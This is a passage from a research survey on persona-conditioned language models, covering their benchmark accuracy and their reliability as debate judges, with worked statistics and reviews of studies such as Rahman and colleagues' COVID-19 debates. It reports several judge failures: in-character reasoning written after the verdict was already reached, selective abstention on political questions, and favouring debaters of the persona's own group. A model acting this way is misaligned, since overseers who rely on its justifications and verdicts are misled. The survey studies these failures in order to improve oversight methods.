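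Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more mistakes when its persona was a richer student. In each of three scenarios, which differed in time pressure and distraction, it got 95% right with the low-status personas (7 errors in 140 answers) and 91% with the high-status ones (15 errors in 168). The difference was not statistically significant. Suresh then repeated the test on this model with 45 personas and 54 questions. The model was again more accurate as a poorer student, this time significantly, and social class accounted for 15% to 19% of the variation in accuracy between personas.

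Among real students, those from richer families score higher, and the profiles gave the model reasons to expect this, but it scored higher as a poorer student. Suresh suggests that Anthropic's training against stereotypes overcorrected, though the study doesn't test that. Another possibility is that the model worked more carefully as a poorer student, since it wrote slightly longer sentences in that role. Either way, the persona affected accuracy on questions where class should not matter. The gap was small in absolute terms, since Claude answered about 95% of the 7,290 questions in the larger test correctly.

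The same personas did change the preferences of all three models, whose answers about risk, patience and choice of college differed clearly between social classes. A designer of persona-conditioned judges would hope for this pattern of different values and unchanged competence. But the comparison is uneven, because the mathematics questions, unlike the preference questions, left almost no room for differences.

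### Losses that every persona shares

Personas can all differ from the baseline much more than they differ from one another. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria and put them to eight models in three mixtures of English and Igbo. They used ten socio-demographic personas, pairing each of five roles, including a professor, a married woman and a teenage boy, with each of two Igbo states.

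The best and worst personas differed by at most 0.8 percentage points in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the paper calls frontier models. Both were well behind the frontier by 2026, so the figure is not evidence about the strongest models of that year.

AfriqueQwen, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on African languages, scored 93.2% without a persona and lost five to six points under every persona. Its scores differed by about a point between personas, so comparing personas only with each other, as Sorokovikova and colleagues did, would have shown almost no effect. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B gained 8 to 13 points under all ten personas, with the largest gain under the professor. Uzor and colleagues think the persona prompted this model to answer more carefully, since a role can't supply missing knowledge.

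Their results also show how a limit on response length can mislead people who test reasoning models. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, appeared to lose 8.5 points with personas. But the researchers had limited each response to 300 tokens, or pieces of words, and the model's reasoning counted towards that limit. About 60% of its responses came back empty and were counted as wrong. Of the responses that contained an answer, 97% were correct. If a persona makes a model reason at greater length, a limit like this can cut the model off before it answers, which is then scored as an error.

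### Rankings that depend on the settings

Only one of these later accuracy studies, *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026), included disabled and religious personas. It tested 41 socio-demographic and occupational personas on five small Llama and Qwen models from 2024. To study stability, Guerra-Solano and Li had each persona answer about 5,000 questions in 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona instruction, four question formats and three temperatures.

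The study found that the best and worst personas changed with the setting. Guerra-Solano and Li therefore argue that a gap between two personas in one setting is poor evidence of a particular bias in a model, and that some apparent stereotypes may come from a mechanism that only occasionally resembles stereotyping. This is a fair warning about small gaps, but it is less convincing as an account of GPT-3.5, where the physically disabled persona scored lower than the able-bodied one on 23 of 24 datasets, averaged over three wordings.

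Accuracy was fairly stable in the larger models. A persona's accuracy changed by an average of about 1 point between two randomly chosen settings in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 6.6 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A change of a point or two can still reorder personas whose scores are that close together.

Another of their measures makes the problem look worse than it is. Of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one of the 48 settings, they calculated the share that it failed to answer correctly in at least one other. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was 58%. This share grows with the number of settings tested, as with the worst of 12 names. A model with an independent 99% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would answer it correctly in all 48 only about 62% of the time.

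### Why the results disagree

The studies differ so much in design that their results don't contradict each other as often as their titles suggest.

| Study | Personas | Newest or strongest models | Main comparison | Disability or religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | jobs and relationships | Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | with no persona | no |
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | socio-demographic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini | between personas | no |
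| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | expert, irrelevant, education | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B | with no persona | no |
| Basil and colleagues | expert, low-knowledge | o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | with no persona | no |
| Suresh | socio-economic | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | between personas | no |
| Uzor and colleagues | socio-demographic | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B | both | no |
| Guerra-Solano and Li | socio-demographic, jobs | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B | between settings | both |

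The choice of personas probably matters most. Gupta and colleagues found 130 significant accuracy drops in the June version of GPT-3.5, and 91 of them (70%) were in the disability and religion groups. A later study without those groups leaves out the personas behind most of the original drops, so its null result can't show that the effect has gone.

The studies also differ in how forcefully they tell the model to adopt a persona. Sorokovikova and colleagues used only a short line such as "You are a Hispanic person", while Gupta and colleagues required the model to stay faithful to the persona. Guerra-Solano and Li, who took some of their wordings from the 2023 study, found that results were most stable with the barest wording and less stable with longer or more abstract ones. A designer who wants a judge to represent a viewpoint faithfully is likely to write a forceful instruction, so tests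 with mild prompts may understate the risk.

Some prompts allow only a letter as the answer. A model that doesn't reason before it responds then can't reason its way to concluding that it is unable to answer, or make a stereotyped assumption in one step and build on it in the next. GPT-3.5 could write out its reasoning in 2023, and a debate judge normally could too. Guerra-Solano and Li found that results were least stable with question formats that asked for an explanation, which suggests that letter-only tests miss part of the effect.

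The papers also summarise their results with different statistics. An average over many personas lets gains and losses cancel, whereas a minimum reflects only the largest loss. Zheng and colleagues could therefore report that most roles make no difference, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues that a persona's favourite colour can sharply lower accuracy, even if both had studied the same answers.

Even so, models do differ in how personas affect them. With the same questions and the same ten personas, Uzor and colleagues found significant losses in AfriqueQwen, significant gains in Llama-3.1-8B and no significant change in Gemini 2.0 Flash, so no single figure for the effect of a persona could describe all three.

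### What nobody has tested on current models

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of the strongest models of late 2026 while they played disabled or religious people. Researchers have tested GPT-5 on mathematics problems as rich and poor students, but not as members of any religion. They have also given GPT-5.4 many socio-demographic personas, but the tasks were everyday decisions and a questionnaire on stigma, which have no correct answers. The 2026 tests that did include disabled and religious personas used small models from 2024.

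Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' study of refusals came closest to filling the gap for open-weight models. Its personas included a physically disabled person and a religious person. Its logical task used 30,000 prompts built on sentence pairs with known labels, so the same responses could also have been scored for accuracy.

The evidence doesn't settle whether current models share GPT-3.5's problem. A drop of a third on questions as easy as those used in 2023 now seems unlikely, because GPT-5 did well under every persona that Suresh tried. Smaller losses on harder questions are quite possible, because o4-mini lost accuracy on doctoral-level science when its persona implied ignorance. The later studies did not test whether models still associate "physically disabled" or "religious" with ignorance.

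A useful test would need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong without a persona, and enough of them. Suppose a persona changes the result on 10% of the questions and costs three percentage points overall. For an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the 5% level, a comparison with the baseline on the same questions needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 questions.

With 100 questions, the smallest loss that such a test would detect as reliably is about nine points.

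## What a persona can do to the evaluation of arguments

Almost all the accuracy figures so far come from models that had to find an answer themselves, whereas a debate judge reads others' answers and decides which has the better support. If a persona makes a model worse at solving problems, and judging draws on the same abilities as solving, then the persona must also make the model a worse judge. Earlier results show that personas can weaken problem solving, at least for some models and personas. The claim that judging draws on the same abilities is easier to doubt.

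### What a judge has to do

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) notes that rating even a single speech requires judging the strength and relevance of its arguments, its organisation and whether its tone is appropriate. A judge choosing between two sides must also follow each side's inferences, check its evidence, notice unanswered objections and weigh the values both sides appeal to. The persona studies cover some of these steps more than others.

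| Step | Nearest task in the persona studies | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an inference | mathematics problems; deciding whether one sentence follows from another | fairly close, though a judge checks steps and a test-taker has to find them |
| Check evidence | science and history questions, some with a passage to read | close when the judge relies on its own knowledge, less so when debaters quote a source |
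| Notice an unanswered objection | none | – |
| Weigh values | the moral scenarios dataset | loose, because the dataset has an answer key and a contested question has none |

The empty row is a serious gap. Debate is supposed to work because an opponent exposes a false claim and the judge notices that the other debater gave no good reply. A persona could make the judge worse at noticing this without lowering any score in the earlier sections.

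Skill at hard problems doesn't guarantee skill at judging speeches either. Sternlicht and colleagues had 23 models rate 631 speeches from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of 15 people per speech. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more as people did. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, but so did o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was among the strongest of its time. A model can disagree with human raters and still be right about an argument, so this result is only weak evidence against the idea that the two skills depend on a shared ability.

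### Does a worse solver make a worse judge?

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the link between answering questions and judging answers to them, without personas. Eleven models answered questions from 21 tasks and then judged whether other models' answers to the same questions were correct. Their judging was scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of approved answers that were correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that the judge approved). On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on those it had answered incorrectly. This looks like strong evidence that if a persona makes a model get some questions wrong, it will also make the model worse at judging answers to those questions.

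Most of that gap could come from somewhere else. Questions that defeat the judge tend to defeat other models too, so most of the answers it sees there are wrong, and all eleven judges approved too many answers. Imagine a judge that approves everything without reading it. Its recall is 1 and its precision is c, the share of answers that are correct, so

F1 = 2c / (1 + c).

If, hypothetically, 80% of the answers are correct on the questions a judge can solve and 20% on the others, a judge that doesn't evaluate the answers at all could score 89% and 33%, as Llama did. The gap between the two scores therefore proves little on its own.

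Lin and colleagues therefore also measured the link with the correctness of the judged answer held fixed. Let G be 1 when the judge solves the question, J be 1 when it judges correctly, and A be 1 when the answer it judges is correct. From the ordinary correlations between these, the partial correlation is

r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)].

With made-up values of 0.3 for r(G,J) and 0.5 for the other two correlations, the partial correlation is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.07, so controlling for the third variable can remove most of an apparent link. Lin and colleagues conclude that solving and judging are only weakly correlated. Across models, though, the better solvers were usually the better judges. A persona that makes a model miss a few scattered questions may therefore do little harm to its judging, while one that weakens it on most questions probably does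 more harm.

When the judge first wrote its own answer and used it as a reference, the correlation rose by 0.35 on average. This technique is attractive for a judge without a persona, but a judge whose persona impairs problem-solving would compare the debaters' claims with an answer that the persona had made worse.

### The case against transfer

In a debate, both sides have a reason to lay out the facts and reasoning that a person taking an exam has to produce alone. If a judge model playing a religious person says it knows no physics, the debaters can supply the physics, and the judge only has to decide which account is coherent.

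The best support for this view comes from judges that had plenty of help. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave small models a question, a reference answer and a student's solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. They then added one of six personas, such as a strict or a lenient grader. Across 64,824 judgments per persona, Qwen3-14B's accuracy differed by only 0.08 percentage points between the best and worst personas. In a different task, *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) had models rate how relevant documents were to a search query, and found that most models' ratings stayed close to those of a standard judge.

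Personas reduced accuracy more for weaker judges in *SLMJury*. The lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 77%, apparently because the model began to reward reasonable attempts. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's from 88% to 76% when the model reasoned before its verdict. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by almost 12 points between personas when it reasoned, but by only about 1 point when it gave one-word verdicts. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a persona more opportunity to influence the model, and a debate judge would normally reason at length.

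A reference answer also helps a judge much more than a debate does, because the judge can rely on it being correct. In a debate, the judge has to decide which of two incompatible accounts to trust. These personas also lack the kind of association that caused most of the harm to GPT-3.5's reasoning, since there is no common stereotype that strict people can't do arithmetic.

Having the material in the prompt did not protect GPT-3.5 from losing accuracy. When assigned a disabled persona, it lost the most accuracy on history questions, which often came with a passage to read. Models can also struggle to check solutions, although *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) notes that this is generally considered easier than finding them. The models it tested could not reliably tell correct solutions to olympiad mathematics problems from solutions with an obvious fallacy. This result dates from early 2025 and is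 weak evidence about the strongest judges of late 2026.

Some transfer therefore seems likely, but a 30% loss on a test doesn't imply 30% more bad verdicts. The loss in verdict accuracy should be largest where the debaters dispute a fact that neither can document, because the judge must then rely on knowledge from its training or on the knowledge it attributes to its persona.

### When the judge declines to decide

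A persona-conditioned judge can fail by abstaining. The software that collects its results must then handle the missing verdict, and how it does so affects measured accuracy more than one might expect.

Let r again be the abstention rate, and let a be the share of correct verdicts among the debates that the judge does decide. If the software replaces each abstention with a coin flip between the two sides, the judge's accuracy is

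(1 − r)a + r/2.

A hypothetical judge that abstains on 30% of debates (r = 0.3) and is correct on 75% of the rest (a = 0.75) can have three different reported accuracies. If the software replaces each abstention with a coin flip, the expected accuracy is 0.525 + 0.15, or 67.5%. If it leaves out the debates where the judge abstained, accuracy is 75%, measured on 70% of the debates. If it records abstentions as ties and counts ties as failures, accuracy is 52.5%. The judge's behaviour is identical in all three cases, so published accuracies for judges that abstain are hard to compare unless the researchers explain how they handled abstentions.

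A careless default is worse than a coin flip because it can favor one side without changing the average accuracy. Suppose a program looks for "B" in the judge's response and otherwise records a win for A. The judge then appears to be right 82.5% of the time when A has the correct answer and 52.5% of the time when B does. If each side is correct equally often, the average is still 67.5%.

Leaving out the missing votes assumes that the judge abstains at random. But a judge with a religious persona might decline to vote mainly in debates that touch on religion. Its score would then cover only the remaining debates, and it would have no influence on the ones where someone most wanted its viewpoint.

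Models abstain selectively on political questions. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four older experiments on motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a conclusion one already wants. Only three models answered often enough in every condition of all four experiments. The missing answers depended more on the prompt than on which company had made the model. These models had no persona, so any abstentions caused by a persona would be additional.

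Missing answers may be less of a problem in debate, where the judge always sees arguments. In an experiment about oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law, six models often gave no opinion in the control condition, where they saw no arguments, but generally answered more often when given some. Reasoning models had the most missing answers, and a few of their responses may have hit the 2,000-token limit before reaching an answer, as happened to GPT-OSS-20B on the Igbo questions.

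### Verdicts with the wrong reasons behind them

A judge's hidden errors do more damage than its abstentions because the software records the errors as ordinary votes. People who run judges often ask for written justifications as a safeguard, and research on hate speech gives some idea of how far to trust them.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and to list the words that decided the label. People had already labelled the posts and marked the important words. The models did the task with no persona and with each of 21 personas defined by a single attribute, such as age, religion or political view.

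The effect on the labels depended on the model. Eleven of the personas made Mistral-Medium significantly more accurate, 16 made Qwen3-32B significantly less accurate, and GPT-OSS-120B changed least. No persona significantly improved any model's choice of words, and several made it worse. So a persona can make a judge's verdicts more accurate without making the judge better at identifying the reasons for them.

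Mistral's gains probably came from less severe ratings. All three models tended to rate posts as worse than the human annotators did, and the personas with the best scores did this less. Those personas also behaved much the same whether a post was about gender, race or religion. If the atheist persona had added insight, one would expect it to help more with posts about religion than with others. A general shift towards leniency would help on every topic, and it would hurt a model that was already too lenient. Whenever a judge does better with a persona, the persona may just be cancelling out a bias in the default judge.

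Personas also changed how easy the reasoning was to read. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, Mistral's reasoning scored 87 with a persona that had no formal education and 28 with a highly educated one. A reader could easily mistake the denser prose for better thinking.

In one of their examples, a post mocks white South Africans for looking "corporate" in swimming costumes, and the human label is hate speech. GPT-OSS labeled it hate speech when given the persona of a highly educated person, offensive as a left-wing person and normal as a right-wing one. As a person with no formal education, the model first reasoned in its usual analytical style and chose "offensive". Then it wrote, "Now the think out loud as a persona with no formal education", and produced a folksy monologue ("I ain't never been to school much") that arrived at the same label, so the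 reasoning in character came after the decision. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but a persona-conditioned judge could do the same, and its user would then be checking a justification that played no part in the verdict.

### Judging by what the group is supposed to believe

A persona can also let the judge reach a verdict without weighing the arguments. A model told to decide as a lifelong Republican could read the motion, guess which side Republicans favour, and vote for that side. The verdict would still look like a faithful representation of a viewpoint. Human judges with the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about at least hold the belief themselves, whereas the model may be wrong about what the group thinks.

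Occhipinti and colleagues found that models showed a group difference that was absent from the human ratings. Women in their data rated comments as no more offensive than the average annotator did, so an accurate judge told to answer as a woman would not have changed its ratings. The instruction-tuned models raised their offensiveness ratings by about 4% of the scale. Asian annotators rated workplace emails as slightly less polite than the average annotator did, but the Asian profile made the models rate them as more polite.

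Better knowledge of a group's beliefs wouldn't fully solve this, because a debate is meant to change minds. In one study from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people lost some confidence in a religious belief when an expert they trusted called its mechanism "a mystery". Models playing these participants matched their initial confidence well in both religion and science. But after the expert's admission, the models' confidence held steady for religion and fell more than people's did for science. Their responses seem to reflect an assumption that mystery is acceptable in religion and embarrassing in science, a sharper distinction than the people actually made. Researchers usually test viewpoint fidelity by comparing opinions, and these models would have passed such a test while misjudging which arguments would persuade the people they represented.

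A persona that states a person's beliefs leaves the model less to infer than one that names only a group. Rahman and colleagues, for example, gave their judges a participant's beliefs about the origin of COVID-19, vaccines and masks, along with the participant's age, politics and other attributes. This should reduce errors about what the person believes before reading an argument, but the model still has to infer how that person would respond to it.

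One way to detect the shortcut is to keep the motion fixed and vary the quality of the arguments. The experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act did this by pairing strong or weak arguments for a policy with strong or weak arguments against it. When Pate and colleagues repeated it with models, the models' ratings of the arguments often didn't follow the intended strength. The ratings from o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 partly followed it on drilling, and only those from Gemini 2.0 Flash did on the DREAM Act. The original researchers had classified the arguments as strong or weak more than a decade earlier, so a model whose ratings differed wasn't necessarily wrong. A different experiment gives cleaner evidence because it kept the arguments the same and changed only the surrounding information, such as which party backed the policy. Most models' ratings of those arguments still varied a good deal.

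Pate and colleagues also checked whether opinions followed the ratings. For each condition, they calculated the average support for the policy, and the average rating of arguments for it minus the average rating of arguments against it. They then ranked the conditions by each measure and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are identical.

| | Drilling and DREAM Act | Tax cuts and education |
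|---|---|---|
| People | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| o3-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked for its reasoning | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The lower figures are a bad sign, because a judge's verdicts should follow from its own assessment of the arguments. The human figures aren't an ideal to aim for, though, because people may score highly partly by calling an argument strong when they already like its conclusion. τ doesn't distinguish this from changing one's mind in response to a strong argument.

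None of the models in the table had a persona. Pate and colleagues added demographic profiles in only one check, on an experiment that asked for opinions rather than ratings of arguments. The profiles changed the models' answers but did not make them follow the human pattern. Nobody has yet measured whether a persona weakens the link between a model's opinion and how it rates the arguments, although the same method could be used to test this.

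### What a panel can repair

Developers who want several viewpoints would probably use a panel of persona-conditioned judges and take a majority vote. Voting can correct individual mistakes only if the judges make different ones.

Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

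If the three judges always make the same errors, the panel is right 70% of the time, like any one of them. If they are all right or all wrong together on 80% of the debates and err independently on the rest, the panel is right 71.7% of the time, so it loses most of the advantage that fully independent errors would give it.

Real panels can score barely higher than their best member. The best panel of three different models in *SLMJury* scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above its best member. It would have scored about 97% if the three models had made independent errors.

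Judges that differ only in their personas should share even more mistakes, since they are the same model. In the hate speech study, GPT-OSS's personas within each group (all the religions, for example) agreed closely, scoring between 0.81 and 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet the model's labels were off by an average of 0.64 steps on the three-step scale with no persona, and still by 0.56 with even the best persona. The personas must therefore have shared a lot of mistakes. Qwen3-32B's personas agreed less, at 0.52 to 0.66, but most of them were also less accurate than the model with no persona.

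Abstentions do surprising harm to a small panel. If one of three independent judges abstains and a coin flip settles any split between the other two, the panel's accuracy with judges of accuracy p is

p² + 2p(1 − p)/2 = p.

If one of the three judges abstains, the panel is no better than a single judge. When each judge is 70% accurate, the abstention removes the entire gain of 8.4 points. The remaining two judges are still useful because a split between them shows that the case is contested.

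A vote also may not make up for the accuracy lost by assigning personas. If a model judges correctly 75% of the time without a persona and 65% with one, the majority vote of three independent persona-conditioned judges is correct only 71.8% of the time. All of this applies to questions with a correct answer. On a question of values, the judges are supposed to disagree, and the result of a vote depends on which personas the developer chose.

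### Whose argument it is

The user's identity can also affect a model's verdict. In a second experiment by Sorokovikova and colleagues, users introduced themselves as male or female, gave an answer to a multiple-choice question, and asked the model whether it was correct. Both sexes gave the same answers. Wherever acceptance rates differed significantly, the model accepted more answers from women, and this was also true of wrong answers.

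The model had become more lenient, since it accepted more wrong answers, and an accuracy score may not show leniency. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is (80 + 70)/2 = 75%. If it accepts 85% of women's correct answers and 35% of their wrong ones, its accuracy for women is also (85 + 65)/2 = 75%. A developer would have to compare acceptance rates to find the bias.

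The experiment shows that a model can grade identical content differently because of an irrelevant detail about its source. It varied the user's identity, so it doesn't show what happens when the judge has a persona. The same models had shown almost no significant differences when they adopted personas to answer MMLU questions. Judging may therefore be a more sensitive test than solving for some biases, and a model that shows no bias when answering questions may still be biased as a judge.

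Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, used a setup closer to a persona-conditioned judge. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 personas defined by gender or race, using the "closely mirror" instruction from Gupta and colleagues' study. In one task, two copies of a model discussed a graduate-level science question, one starting from the correct answer and the other from a wrong one. In the other, one copy tried to persuade another to change its position on a claim about politics, ethics or society. The researchers generated the opening messages beforehand, without personas, and swapped the identities attached to them, so the content stayed the same.

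They measured two things about each persona p, using a partner with no persona. Its trustworthiness is the share of cases in which the partner adopts its position. Its insistence is

I(p) = 1 − (share of cases in which the model with persona p adopts the partner's position).

Insistence matters more here because it describes a model that decides, in persona, whether to accept an argument. In the persuasion task, insistence varied by 4 to 10 percentage points between the most and least insistent gender personas, depending on the model, and by 5 to 7 points between racial personas. Trustworthiness varied more. GPT-4o accepted arguments from a White persona 66% of the time, at least 10 points below its rate for the same arguments from any other racial persona.

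When both models had personas, each was more easily persuaded by a model whose persona was from the same group. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed its position in 46% of cases when the two personas had the same race, compared with 34% over all pairs. A debate judge that did this would favour a debater who claimed to belong to its persona's group, or perhaps one who only sounded like a member. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, which used personas with several attributes, liberal and open-minded personas persuaded others more often and reached agreement sooner.

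These biases can affect whether the final answer is right. In longer discussions of the science questions, GPT-4o's final accuracy was 10% higher when Black personas started with the correct answer and White personas with the wrong one than when the researchers reversed the roles. The researchers fixed only the opening messages. The models wrote the later ones in persona, so the difference may partly reflect how well each persona argued, as well as how the models judged what they read.

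The set-up also differs from a debate. Li and colleagues gave the listener a position to defend, whereas a debate judge starts without one and hears both sides. They also told each model who the other was, which a debate doesn't require. They tested neither religion nor disability, so the personas that did worst at solving problems are again missing.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) uses a design that could separate a judge's response to an argument from its response to an identity. A model states its position on a political question, then talks for five turns with one user, or with two who disagree. The researchers set each simulated user's politics, rhetorical strategy, competence and stance independently, so an expert and a poorly informed user can defend the same side. Assigning the politics to the model instead would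 test a persona-conditioned judge. If the judge could still tell the expert from the poorly informed user when both opposed its assigned politics, the persona would not have impaired that ability.

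## Debate experiments with persona-conditioned judges

Rahman and colleagues came closest to directly testing a persona-conditioned judge. In their debates about COVID-19, personas seemed to make the judge more accurate. This result needs explaining if personas tend to weaken reasoning, as the benchmark losses suggest.

### Personas copied from real people

The study used 121 claims from a fact-checking dataset whose labels come from scientific articles. Some claims concern public controversies, such as whether hydroxychloroquine reliably helps hospital patients. Others are obscure, such as whether ferrets pass the COVID-19 virus to one another differently than humans do.

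In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They debated for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The debaters could cite web pages from a prepared pool, which included misinformation that supported the incorrect side. The judge saw only what the debaters wrote.

Rahman and colleagues first ran the experiment with human judges: 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. All 68 people judged consultancies. The researchers then picked the 51 who had engaged carefully to judge debates.

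Each AI persona was based on one of these people. The prompt gave the person's age, gender, politics, income, ethnicity, education, religion, first language and the kind of place they grew up in. It also listed their yes-or-no answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. In the "private" condition, the debaters knew nothing about the persona. In the "public" condition, they received the whole profile and an instruction to use it to their advantage.

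| Judge | Correct verdicts after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona, known to the debaters | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona, unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |

The four AI figures match 190, 187, 169 and 171 correct verdicts out of 242, which would be two verdicts on each claim. If so, the private persona got 18 more verdicts right than the default judge, a gain of 7.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is about 8 points either way if all the verdicts are independent, and about 11 points if the two verdicts on a claim always agree. So it isn't certain that the personas helped, but a true loss of more than about four points would be surprising. The paper's own significance tests compare the personas with the human judges, not with the default judge.

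### What else changed with the persona

The persona prompt also changed the judge's instructions. The default prompt calls the model "an expert judge", and the persona prompt leaves out "expert". It adds that a quoted point counts as verified only if it comes with a link, and that the judge should challenge claims without one. Before its verdict, the judge must note any important claims made without proper evidence and assess how well each debater criticised the other's evidence. It must also rate its confidence.

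These are good instructions for any judge, and they might have raised accuracy without a persona. Rahman and colleagues don't report a control that gave the default judge the same rules, or one that gave it irrelevant text of the same length. The debates may have differed too. In the paper's sample transcripts, the debates with persona judges all cite web pages, while one of the two with a default judge ran without web access. If the 69.8% includes debates without web access, the default judge had poorer evidence in those debates.

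The gain may also come from the list of beliefs. One of the 13 questions is whether people without symptoms can transmit the virus, and one of the claims is that such "stealth" transmission plays only a minor role. A persona copied from someone with mainstream views therefore contains a strong hint. A sceptic's profile may contain misleading hints, but GPT-4o already had a lot of information about COVID-19 and could have ignored them. A bare social label such as "a religious person" contains no such hints, so a gain from a profile like this doesn't show what effect a label would have.

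The most important missing figure is the persona judges' accuracy by belief group. If the mainstream personas were right 85% of the time and an equal number of sceptical ones 69.6%, the average would still be 77.3%, but the sceptical judges would have gained nothing. Among the people, the two groups hardly differed before the debates, when the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the others 64.2%. Their beliefs about COVID-19 evidently had little bearing on most of these claims, which makes the claims an easy test of whether a judge can set its assigned beliefs aside.

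The study also can't show whether the persona judges made better use of the arguments. The human judges gave verdicts before and after the debate, but the AI judges were prompted only for a final verdict. A persona could therefore have improved the model's guess about a claim without changing how it weighed the debate. The paper also doesn't report how many times the AI judges abstained. The prompt required "True" or "False", and if abstentions counted as errors, they made up less than a quarter of the verdicts.

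It is unclear whether the gain extends beyond COVID-19. In the paper's appendices, Rahman and colleagues test judges on 184 climate claims, but only judges without personas. About 80% of those claims were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have scored well. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they mention climate change alongside COVID-19 but give the same accuracy figures for AI judges, 78.5% and 69.8%.

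Still, the result is evidence against the simple prediction that attributes which lower accuracy on benchmarks will also make a model a much worse judge. The profiles included a religion, an education level and a political stance, all of which have lowered some models' accuracy on benchmarks, yet GPT-4o's performance did not collapse as GPT-3.5's had. However, none of the profiles included a disability, and each attribute was one line in a long description, where Zhou and colleagues found that attributes have much weaker effects.

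### Did the model judge like the person it copied?

Rahman and colleagues tested whether the personas reproduced people's judgments by rerunning every claim that a person had judged and counting how often the model reached the same verdict. The table shows the percentage agreement.

| Protocol and group | Default judge | Persona judge |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, everyone | 52.2 | 64.7 |
| Consultancy, mainstream | 53.7 | 67.4 |
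| Consultancy, sceptical | 50.7 | 62.0 |
| Debate, everyone | 67.9 | 66.1 |
| Debate, mainstream | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Debate, sceptical | 70.4 | 64.8 |

In debate, the personas made the model more accurate but did not make its judgments more like those of the people they represented. Agreement with the sceptics fell by 5.6 percentage points, but this is a net difference of only 12 sessions out of 216 and could be chance.

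Agreement with people should have risen even if the personas captured nothing about them. People were right 70.1% of the time, so a judge that is right more often will usually agree with them more often. A judge that was always right would have agreed with them in 70.1% of the sessions, more than either version of GPT-4o did.

A better sign of simulation is whether the model repeats a person's mistakes. Let h be the share of sessions in which the person is right, j the share in which the judge is right, and g their rate of agreement. With only two possible verdicts, the share in which both are wrong is

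W = (1 + g − h − j) / 2.

For the default judge, W = (1 + 0.679 − 0.701 − 0.698)/2 = 0.14. People were wrong in 29.9% of the sessions, so the default judge repeated about 47% of their mistakes. For the private persona, W is about 0.094, or 31% of their mistakes. These estimates assume that the judges' overall accuracy also holds for the rerun sessions, but the difference between them is large. GPT-4o probably shared fewer of these people's errors when it was given personas meant to make it resemble them.

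In consultancy, the effect of personas looks more like simulation, since agreement rose by 12.5 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that consultancy needs personas to model human decisions, while debate captures the variety of human judgment without them. This may be because a judge who hears only one side has to rely more on prior beliefs, which the persona supplies.

Another possible explanation is that the persona prompt simply made the model readier to accept an argument that came with links. According to the paper's breakdown of the human results, people ended up on the consultant's side in 327 of 448 sessions. Always believing the consultant would therefore have matched them 73% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the persona judge, provided the reruns kept each consultant on the same side. Giving each judge the profile of someone other than the participant it is compared with would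 help settle this, because if agreement stayed at 65%, the model was not simulating anyone in particular.

The sample transcripts also show little sign of the personas. In the four debates with persona judges, the judge asks for statistics, definitions and clearer evidence, and never mentions its background or beliefs. By contrast, a sceptical human judge in one of the consultancies wrote, "i think the spread of covid was over rated". These transcripts are examples the researchers chose, so they may not be typical.

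In one debate, the judge failed to act on an inadequate reply. The claim, which the dataset labels false, was that the new coronavirus is genetically dissimilar to those found in pangolins. The debater defending it said that virologists count viruses as closely related only above 95% similarity. The judge, which had a sceptic's persona, asked twice about the usual thresholds, and both times the debater gave 95% without a source. The judge then accepted the claim, despite its instructions to challenge statements that lacked evidence. We can't tell whether the persona affected this decision.

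### Judges given a false belief

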